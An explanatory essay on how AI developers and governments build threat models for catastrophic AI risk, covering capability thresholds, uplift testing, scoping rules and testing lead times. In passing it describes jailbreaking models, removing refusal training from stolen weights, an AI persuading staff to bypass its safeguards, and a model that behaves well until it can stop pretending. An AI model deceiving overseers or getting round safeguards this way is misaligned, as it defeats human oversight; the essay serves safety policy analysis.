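# How threat models for catastrophic AI risk should handle sudden capability gains and uncertain credibility

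## What a threat model is and what makes a threat credible

In AI safety, a threat model is a stated chain of steps by which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause a specified harm. It covers who or what acts, what the AI system makes possible, how the actor gets access to it, what obstacles remain, and how much damage follows. Governments and developers of the most capable ("frontier") models use threat models to decide what to test for and guard against. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their frontier models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The most common threat models in those policies are AI help with biological weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

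The older cybersecurity meaning of "threat model" fits AI a little awkwardly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that usually involves an adversary who means to cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Developers mostly ignore the distinction. METR's list of threat models includes automated AI research, which need not involve an attacker, so in practice the first link of the chain can be a person or the AI system.

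### One threat model, link by link

The standard worked example is a model that advises a non-expert on building a biological or chemical weapon. Holden Karnofsky set it out in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He helped METR develop the idea of company safety policies in 2023 and later joined the AI developer Anthropic.

His actor has a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The choice of actor matters because few people have the skills to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use those skills. The worry is that AI could enlarge that group.

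Karnofsky therefore has in mind a model that can stand in for a human expert, which takes more than knowing facts. It would give dedicated, interactive advice and could look at a photo of work in progress and spot what went wrong. The actor can get access to this capability in two ways. The first is to use the model as an ordinary customer and "jailbreak" it, meaning find a pattern of dialogue that gets past its training to refuse. The second is to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and undo the refusal training directly.

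The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that hands-on ("tacit") knowledge and physical execution are still substantial barriers, though it also reports an analysis that calls those barriers overstated. Karnofsky says that tight enough controls on key materials, such as synthetic DNA, might make the weapon infeasible even with expert advice. He does not set an exact cut-off for "catastrophic" harm, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

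Other authors divide the chain into fewer links. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides it into capability, threat source and environment. Chin divides it into a hazard (the capable model), an event (the release of the agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). In all these versions, capability is one link among several. Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk, so a test score is an input to a threat model and never its result.

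### From the chain to a threshold and a commitment

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. A developer can derive one from the example by holding the other links (the actor, the budget and the suppliers) fixed and asking how good the model's advice would have to be before the attempt had a serious prospect of success. Karnofsky sets this level, which he calls a tripwire, at advice that would give the actor a substantial chance, for instance greater than 10 percent, of producing and releasing the weapon. Google DeepMind's published policy, as METR quotes it, describes a similar procedure of tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

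A threshold obtained this way depends on everything the analyst held fixed. If suppliers start to screen DNA orders better, the same advice gives the actor a smaller chance of success, so the threshold should rise. The threshold should fall if the actor has studied some biology at university, because Chan and colleagues expect such users to ask sharper questions and judge the answers better than a novice.

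The threshold becomes the "if" in what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment or, where necessary, development. The weapons case has two safeguards, one for each route of access. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can manage neither should not deploy or even keep the model. In principle, a developer could instead prevent the model from gaining the capability by removing the relevant knowledge from the training data. Karnofsky doubts this is easy, because it is hard to find all of that data and removing it might damage the model's general grasp of chemistry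 and biology.

The commitments have turned out less firm than the formula suggests. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports two of the reasons. A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and a company that must adopt very costly safeguards at a threshold has a motive not to declare that it has reached the threshold.

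### Uplift and elicitation

Uplift is the quantity of interest in judging whether a model is near the threshold. It is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes uplift for novices as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a complex task requires.

Karnofsky sketches the ideal experiment. Testers would recruit determined people who match the actor in the threat model, give half of them the AI model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, ask both groups to produce and release the weapon, and compare the success rates. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to see where advice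 helps most. The cheapest method, and by far the most common in 2024, was to ask the model relevant questions and score its answers.

Measured uplift depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with the other tools available today, the second of two equally capable models would show no uplift. Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Chan and colleagues expect a state programme to gain less in relative terms than a lone actor, because it can already do much more without the model, and they ask evaluators to report uplift separately for each group of users.

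Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. A model that fails may succeed with a different prompt, further training on the task ("fine-tuning"), or extra tools, and a real attacker will try all of these. Claude 3 Opus did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that it might have under-elicited the model. Tests also sometimes overstate a model's ability because it memorized similar problems in training. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a clear failure after serious elicitation is fairly good evidence that the model is some way from the threshold, while a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest that the threshold is close, before anyone has shown that a model has crossed it.

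### Possible, plausible, probable, credible

People who argue about threat models use these four words as if they were interchangeable. A threat is possible if nothing known rules it out. A developer who tried to prepare for every possible threat would never finish.

Plausibility also requires someone to lay out the steps and defend each of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a usable standard from Meta, which counts a catastrophic outcome as plausible if one can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one threat scenario along that pathway that testers could simulate. This standard does not measure how often the scenario would happen.

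In ordinary English, "probable" means more likely than not. Risk analysts care less about whether a risk passes that threshold than about having some estimate of its likelihood, whether a number or a rough grade such as "unlikely". Touzet and colleagues separate scenario building, which supplies plausible pathways, from risk estimation, which attaches likelihood and severity to them. Risk estimation is harder than it looks. If a weapon takes five steps and an assisted novice has an even chance at each, multiplying gives about a 3 percent chance of success. But that calculation assumes the steps are independent, and they may well not be, since a model good enough to rescue the novice at one step is probably good enough at the next. If the novice would either succeed at all five steps or fail at all five, the chance would be 50 percent. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates for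 tending to overlook such dependencies.

A credible threat is one that the assessor takes seriously enough to prepare for. It need not be probable: people insure their houses against fire without believing that a fire is probable. How likely a threat must be to count as credible depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the preparation would be, so the word means little unless the assessor states the threshold.

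### What the word "credible" is about

Even with a stated standard, two people can disagree about whether a threat is credible because they are thinking of different parts of it.

Calling a threat credible can mean that its mechanism is plausible, so that the chain of events would lead to catastrophe if someone started it. On one reading, sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI does poorly by this standard. Chin observes that arguments for it typically leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default outcome given certain assumptions, and he had to borrow a fictional scenario to draw his diagram. Readers who want to see each step will not find the threat credible, though those who accept the assumptions will not much mind the gaps.

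Credibility may also mean intent. The weapons case meets this test well because there are precedents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, intended to build chemical and biological weapons and put great effort and expense into them, but its capability fell short, and Karnofsky describes the projects as ultimately unsuccessful. The test may not apply when the AI system is itself the actor. In Chin's takeover scenario, the AI need not intend the outcome; it only has to be competent enough to carry out plans that lead to it.

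When a threat could materialize is also a separate question. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory validated it, but they think the barriers between designing a pathogen and making it are shrinking. Someone who dismisses that threat today may accept every link in the chain and disagree only about the timing.

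A threat's credibility also depends on the quality of the evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. Karnofsky calls the range between demonstrably low and demonstrably high risk a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. A threat in the grey zone can have a good mechanism and willing actors, and could happen soon, yet still fail to convince anyone who asks for proof.

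Writers can easily slip from one sense of "credible" to another. Chin applies the word to a danger when he cites the view that cyberwarfare poses a "credible threat" of catastrophe, and to evidence when he notes the absence of "credible claims" that AI models suggest new routes to bioweapons.

### Three scoping rules

A scoping rule determines which threats a threat model includes. The narrowest rule includes only threats that current models could make real. That rule would have excluded the weapons example in September 2024, when Karnofsky himself thought the best models probably lacked the capability. Nobody would then have had to design a test or a safeguard for it.

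A wider rule admits capabilities that the assessor expects within a stated period. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, applies part of this rule by requiring developers to consider, when they review their safety frameworks, how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. Whether the rule includes a threat in time depends on the accuracy of the forecast and the length of the period. Anthropic switched to stronger protections eight months after Karnofsky's paper, so an accurate forecast would have included the threat in time under a 12-month rule but not under a six-month one. The narrower rule and this wider one together make up near-term scoping.

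Conditional scoping includes a threat now but delays burdensome safeguards until a model reaches a threshold. An if-then commitment is conditional scoping in the form of a promise. Karnofsky recommends it partly because people can support it without agreeing on when the capability will arrive, since little beyond testing is required until it does. The European Commission text also includes this element, because a developer who sorts a risk into tiers must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Developers still have to judge timing, because some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, take so long to build and check that work on them may have to begin well before the threshold. Someone also has to decide which threats are worth testing for.

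The dispute over threat models comes down to three questions. Should developers and governments adopt near-term scoping, which excludes a threat for being distant even if its mechanism is plausible? What happens to a threat model scoped to today's capabilities if there is a sudden gain, in which capability exceeds the safety margin before the safeguards are ready? And what should a developer or government do about a threat in the grey zone, where the harm would be very large, the safeguards are expensive, and nobody can show that the risk is either high or low?

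## Should scenarios be limited to threats that are credible in the near term?

People who favour limiting scenarios to near-term threats can accept that more distant threats are possible. But they think preparing for those threats harms everyone now by using up scarce attention and holding back useful technology, when the threats may never materialise and the safeguards may not fit the systems that eventually arrive.

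### The case for a limit

For every threat on its list, a developer has to decide how capable a model must be before the threat is real, build tests for that capability, work out the safeguards, and make sure it keeps running the tests and acts on the results. A developer that tries to do this for forty threats will probably do it badly for most of them. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, similarly argues that researchers should deal with the more urgent harms first because their resources are limited.

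Even people who want developers to prepare for catastrophes have to leave most scenarios out. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria that a capability should meet before developers make an if-then commitment about it:

- It connects to a plausible threat model, so that wide deployment without special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
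- Bringing the risk down to a low level could take difficult safeguards. If quick, cheap measures would do, developers can simply take them.
- Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", his name for the hardest tests that developers could, in principle, run and use for key decisions.
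- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky never puts numbers on "nontrivial" and "substantial". If they meant 1 percent and 10 percent, the expected loss would be $1 billion in either case, and a safeguard that cost more would not be worth having. The cost includes the benefits people lose while a developer delays or restricts a model, which he thinks could be significant. The damage estimate must also allow for how society would respond. AI that is very good at fraud might fail this criterion, because banks would spend more on detection after the first incidents, probably using the same kind of AI.

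Karnofsky gives no date for "relatively soon" and calls such predictions a fraught exercise. He keeps the list short in three other ways. He mostly considers abilities that at least some humans have, and asks what would happen if a model matched a certain kind of expert and many people could run copies of it. He imagines the AI working through a computer, as a remote employee would, which excludes in-person spying. He also drops a capability if another on the list would give early warning of it, so he lists automated AI research but not automated research in other fields. This leaves six capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and AI research.

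Remote scenarios are also hard to test. To test whether a model could coach novices in weapon-making, testers can have novices use it for a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. It is much harder to know what to test for a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) has become the best-known statement of the sceptical view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay with the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer and user with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further observation or research could settle the matter. For example, astronomers in early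 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. A 10 percent estimate of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement will resolve it in that way.

"AI as Normal Technology" casts doubt on the paperclip maximizer scenario by arguing that organizations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

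Asteroid YR4 is an odd example to use in arguing that threat models should exclude speculative risks. Astronomers kept measuring it while the danger was speculative, and their measurements showed whether the danger was real. If research could show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, that is a good reason to list the threat and fund the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition supports a narrower claim, that governments should not impose heavy restrictions because of a speculative risk alone.

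Narayanan and Kapoor's case for that narrower claim is good. Safeguards designed for unknown systems may be the wrong ones, and some do harm if the guess about those systems is wrong. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, a policy they call nonproliferation, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. A flaw in one widely used model would then expose every product built on it, much as computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. A government cannot compromise between these two policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it can choose between them by calculating the risks. Insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an exact model, and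 their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the question of legitimacy, holding that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes how the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors for its own use, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The history is mixed, though, as the paper also mentions that terrorist attacks with dynamite led to a lasting growth in surveillance that the public accepted.

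### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience rather than impose restrictions. This means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third would help however AI develops, and includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and defences against risks already identified. The fourth, which includes open model releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these last measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

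This differs from near-term scoping because Narayanan and Kapoor include a sudden increase in offensive capability, such as one that helps bioterrorists, among the shocks that society should be able to absorb. They want governments to prepare for that possibility before it is close, using measures that work without a forecast. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA is a good example because it hinders bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, another limit to the argument is that it does not extend to laws about the harms of today's AI or of the more powerful versions expected soon.

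### The case against

Attention is limited, so an assessor has to leave something out, but it need not be the distant threats. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review mandated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, also narrowed its scope. It kept the risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, including uncertain ones that could be severe, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. Brookings would have cut the distant threats instead. Choosing between these approaches requires comparing how large the harms are, how likely they are, how soon they could occur, and whether anybody else is working on them.

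Some safeguards also take a long time to build. Karnofsky gives three examples: getting models to refuse dangerous requests reliably, protecting model weights from determined thieves, and having a sound plan against AI systems that seek power on their own. As of December 2024, nobody had fully solved any of these problems, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would by a given date. If a threat enters the threat model only when AI systems are about to pose it, work on the safeguards may begin too late.

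A defender of the limit can answer that developers should start early on safeguards that take a long time to build and help against many threats. Weight security is an obvious example, since it matters for any misuse of a stolen model. This is sensible, but a defender who says it accepts that developers should prepare for threats outside the limit. The answer also doesn't cover safeguards that take just as long to build but help against only one threat.

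Learning from experience is harder when harms cannot be undone. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how probable this is. Narayanan and Kapoor's success stories are mostly about damage that people could repair. Early computer worms cost billions of dollars, and afterwards software makers patched faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. A society can adapt this way only if it is still able to prepare for another attack after the first one.

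Narayanan and Kapoor answer the concern about biological weapons by pointing out that an attacker must still buy materials, obtain equipment and acquire practical skill, and that governments can interfere with each of these steps now. But they also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, which they attribute partly to a system of government with too many points at which someone can block action. An assessor who leaves out a threat because society could become resilient to it is therefore relying on defences that nobody has built.

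In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to redesign a company's workflow before using a new tool. The essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly. He is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In his slides on the original essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Even if that forecast is right about the economy, it gives no reason to think that a misuse threat is decades away.

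*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to a different step. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, and that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. Much of the dispute over the word "normal" therefore makes little difference to what anyone should prepare for.

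Their remaining answer to Thompson is that restrictions provide very little extra time, because openly available models trail the best ones by a few months and a dangerous capability will soon be widely available whatever the leading companies do. That may well be right. But if a capability spreads within a few months of first appearing, schools, hospitals and power companies need to start strengthening their defences while it is still a forecast. The short lag is therefore at least as strong an argument against limiting scenarios to near-term threats as it is against restrictions.

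### Waiting for evidence

Preparation is harder to defer because evidence does not always come before harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition of their report warned that, if governments wait, a sudden leap in capability might make mitigation impossible. People on both sides of the argument recognize the problem. Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report does not claim to represent every contributor's views.

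Bommasani and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by widening what counts as evidence. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Besides observed harms, they would use historical comparisons, models, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

The nuclear example proves less than it seems to, because physicists could calculate the energy of a bomb from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. They are right that evidence-based policy does not require waiting until people have died, but that does not mean every AI scenario is as well supported as the bomb was. To keep the analysis disciplined, they ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk,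 which is the risk a model adds to what search engines and other existing tools already make possible.

Newsom had taken a similar position in his veto message, which the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He would not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. According to the committee, SB 53, the bill that followed his working group's report, was much narrower than the one he had vetoed.

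Almost everybody in this debate supports producing more evidence. Bommasani and colleagues want public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes agreement among researchers worldwide, also calls for better reporting by frontier developers. These measures are less burdensome than restrictions and will reveal some threats early. But an incident system cannot record a catastrophe that has not happened, so it helps least with the threats that a near-term limit would leave out.

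### Whose near term?

A limit based on time also requires a forecast, and forecasts differ. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress will slow down before 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically. Bommasani and colleagues found that experts who look at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control place the danger anywhere from a few months to decades away. Under a 12-month limit, some of these experts would include all of these threats and others would include none, so the choice of forecaster would largely determine the threat model.

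Short-term forecasts can be useful. Bommasani and colleagues report that in February 2025 Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and the company added such safeguards in May. Anthropic could make this forecast because it was already testing for a threat that its models did not yet pose. Supporters of near-term scoping could fairly count the forecast as a success, but if Anthropic had considered only threats that current models could already pose, it would have had no test results to base the forecast on.

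The wording of the limit also affects which threats are included. Karnofsky asks whether a capability *might* emerge relatively soon, so he would include a threat that forecasters disagree about. A rule that required the assessor to *expect* the capability within a year would exclude the same threat. His use of one capability as an early warning for another is less reliable, because it assumes that they will arrive in the right order. If a model became dangerous in some other field of research before it could automate AI research, the warning would come late.

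### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators worked with a credibility limit for decades. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The AEC had no history of accidents to learn from. A *Book Review* of the nuclear history *Safe Enough?* explains that officials imagined the worst realistic reactor accident and asked designers to prove that the reactor would be safe even then. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor, applicants called this the "maximum credible accident", and their assumptions about it varied widely until the AEC set a standard method.

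Judgements about nuclear safety came under pressure in the 1950s. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a commissioner who feared in 1955 that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year, the Atomic Energy Commission let a consortium start building an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo, although its own safety advisers did not have enough information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

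The worst accident was also not always the most important one to plan for. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the British expert F. R. Farmer thought the choice of accidents arbitrary and in 1967 proposed considering a range of them by probability and consequence. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study did so by adding up the chances of many chains of component failures. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that reactor design centred on. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but it put the estimate aside for further study and built no higher defences. A wave of roughly that height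 struck in 2011.

AI developers share two of these weaknesses. They have a commercial interest in what counts as credible, and a single dramatic scenario can distract them from likelier ones. The comparison is weaker on timing. The AEC excluded accidents because they were improbable, whereas near-term scoping excludes threats because they are distant. Reactor designs also stay much the same for decades while operators collect data on failures, but an AI developer may have a new model within months. The AEC was more cautious in one respect, because it made designers plan for an accident that nobody had seen.

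### Does conditional scoping satisfy both sides?

Conditional scoping lists a threat now but postpones the burdensome safeguards until a threshold is reached, which addresses much of the case for limiting scenarios to near-term threats. Tests are much less burdensome than restrictions, the public keeps the benefits of a model until the threshold, and engineers can design the safeguards when they know more about the system. People who worry about distant threats get those threats listed and someone made responsible for watching them, even if the two sides disagree about when the threats might arrive.

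The expected date of a threat still matters for deciding when to start building safeguards. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a developer that starts only when a model reaches the threshold will have it two years late. Governments face the same problem with institutions. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, argues that they should build the capacity to oversee AI now and leave open how they will use it. The essay assumes that transformative AI, which it defines as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. Anyone who rejects that forecast has much less reason to support funding the institutions.

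Karnofsky's criterion about difficult safeguards removes part of the problem. Easy measures do not need a threshold, because developers can take them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. DNA screening comes close to this because it is already useful against ordinary bioterrorism, so nobody needs to settle when AI will make it urgent. On biological weapons, supporters of if-then commitments and supporters of resilience can agree on much of what to do first.

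They still disagree about what should happen at the threshold. An if-then commitment typically ends in tighter control of the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor think works poorly against misuse. A request for a persuasive email, for example, does not reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Imposing the control later does not solve this problem. Their objection is weaker when the decision is whether to release a model at all, and in their 2026 essay they accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Their argument about legitimacy is also much weaker when a company makes the commitment voluntarily, although it would apply again if a government made the commitment compulsory.

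The threshold must also be something a tester can observe, which is a harder problem. For persuasion, Karnofsky uses the cost of changing a vote. He adds that a model that did this far more cheaply than existing campaigns could be an early sign of a worse danger, an AI that talks employees into bypassing its safeguards. But some people fear a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it. Others think a superintelligent system would defeat any attempt at detection, in which case a threshold based on its behaviour would never be triggered. A developer could instead base the threshold on a measurable capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, and require protection against deception once a model has it. That works only if the capability appears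 before the deception becomes dangerous.

The arguments for a near-term limit are therefore much stronger for expensive restrictions than for the list of threats. Writing down a distant threat and what would make it urgent takes little effort, and a developer who has done so can still decline to spend money on it this year. The decision is harder when a safeguard is slow to build, expensive, and useful against only one threat. The developer then has to compare how long the safeguard would take with how fast models are improving.

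## How much warning a threat model needs when capabilities rise quickly

A developer can safely leave a threat out of its threat model only if it will notice models approaching the dangerous capability in time to build the safeguard. Whether it will notice in time depends on how often it tests, how long the safeguard takes to build, and how fast models improve. A short formula combines these three factors.

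### The lead-time condition

A threat model should start by measuring, in doublings, the gap between what the best AI model can do now and the capability threshold. If the model would have to become eight times as capable to reach the threshold, the gap is three doublings.

In the worst case, the developer tests a model, finds the gap just wide enough to justify doing nothing, and does not test again for T months. It then sees how far the gap has narrowed and starts work on the safeguard, which takes L months. If capability doubles every D months, it doubles (T + L) / D times before the safeguard is ready.

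The developer also needs some room for surprises. A new model may land above the trend, so add J doublings for the largest jump the developer wants to be ready for. The test may have understated what the model could do, so add E doublings for measurement error. The threat can safely stay off the list as long as the measured gap is at least

(T + L) / D + J + E

Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs twelve months to build and check a safeguard. If capability doubles every seven months, models gain about 2.6 doublings in those eighteen months, so the threshold has to be at least 6 times current capability. If capability doubles every four months, models gain 4.5 doublings, and the threshold has to be at least 23 times current capability. Allowing one more doubling for a sudden jump and another for error multiplies both thresholds by four, to about 24 and 91 times.

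A developer that plans only for threats that current models can carry out has a gap of zero, because it starts work when the threat is already possible. It meets the condition only if the safeguard already exists and its tests are continuous and exact.

These inputs are illustrative. The two doubling times resemble published trends in the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. A time horizon does not measure danger, so a model that can finish a software task 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. It may still be bad at spotting what went wrong in a photo of a laboratory bench. To use the formula properly, a developer needs a scale for measuring both the model's capability and the threshold for a particular threat, and for most threats nobody has a good one.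 Developers can still use the formula to identify plans that would fail on any reasonable inputs.

It also shows how far ahead a scoping rule must extend. The developer in the example needs 18 months of warning whatever the doubling time, plus the time trend growth would take to cover J and E. The total is 32 months if capability doubles every seven months and 26 months if it doubles every four. A 12-month rule is too short in both cases. Even with no jumps or errors, a threat slightly more than 12 months away at one review will be about six months away at the next, and the safeguard will arrive six months late.

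### Which change helps most

The table varies one input at a time and holds J and E at one doubling each. The figures show how far beyond current models the threshold must be, as a multiple.

| Developer's practice | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 6 months, safeguard takes 12 | 24 times | 91 times |
| Tests every 3 months instead | 18 times | 54 times |
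| Builds the safeguard in 6 months instead | 13 times | 32 times |
| Has the safeguard ready in advance | 7 times | 11 times |

A month saved on testing reduces the required gap as much as a month saved on building, but there are more months to save on building. With a four-month doubling time, a developer that could test continuously would still need a 32-fold gap, the same as one that kept testing every six months and halved its building time.

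Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company changed this to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. In the example, when capability doubles every four months, testing every three months instead of six reduces the growth between tests by three quarters of a doubling. Hurried tests would cancel that gain if they added the same amount to the error.

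*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of this kind of testing, separates the same two problems. Tests can underestimate the danger (bias), and testers can learn late that a model has crossed the threshold (lag). In one scenario, new capabilities look safe after limited testing, and then minor concerns surface. The paper infers that bias and lag may both be large in this case, and recommends that a cautious government fund better tests that go beyond the problems already reported.

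Building safeguards early helps most, but it requires knowing what to build. When nobody knows, a developer may still be able to apply a cruder measure quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists several for when a model needs stronger protection that isn't ready yet. The company could block the model's responses in the dangerous area, answer those requests with a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic required such measures to give the same assurance as the full safeguard, which is a demanding standard for an improvised measure. If they could not meet it, the company would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

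A developer can also set its alarm lower, so that a test result well short of the capability threshold starts the work. This provides the warning the developer needs rather than reducing how much it needs, and it causes more false alarms. It doesn't help if the gap is already too small.

The developer could instead stop training when the alarm sounds. Its own models then stop improving while it builds the safeguard, so L drops out of the formula and the margin is the same as if the safeguard were ready in advance. Other companies' models keep improving during that time.

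### The margins that developers wrote down

The early company policies relied on this last option. Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally good model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed to have its tests give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It made this sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

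That leaves a factor of 1.5 after the interval. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about two more. Two months is long enough to run the tests but far too short to build a safeguard that takes a year. To address this shortfall, Anthropic promised to pause training if the required security was not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

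Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, left a smaller safety margin. Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted early-warning tests that it was confident a model would trigger before coming within that same distance of a critical capability level, Google's name for a capability threshold. Because this buffer was only as large as the interval between tests, a model just outside it at one test could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time even to analyse the results. If safeguards were not ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols such as more precise tests.

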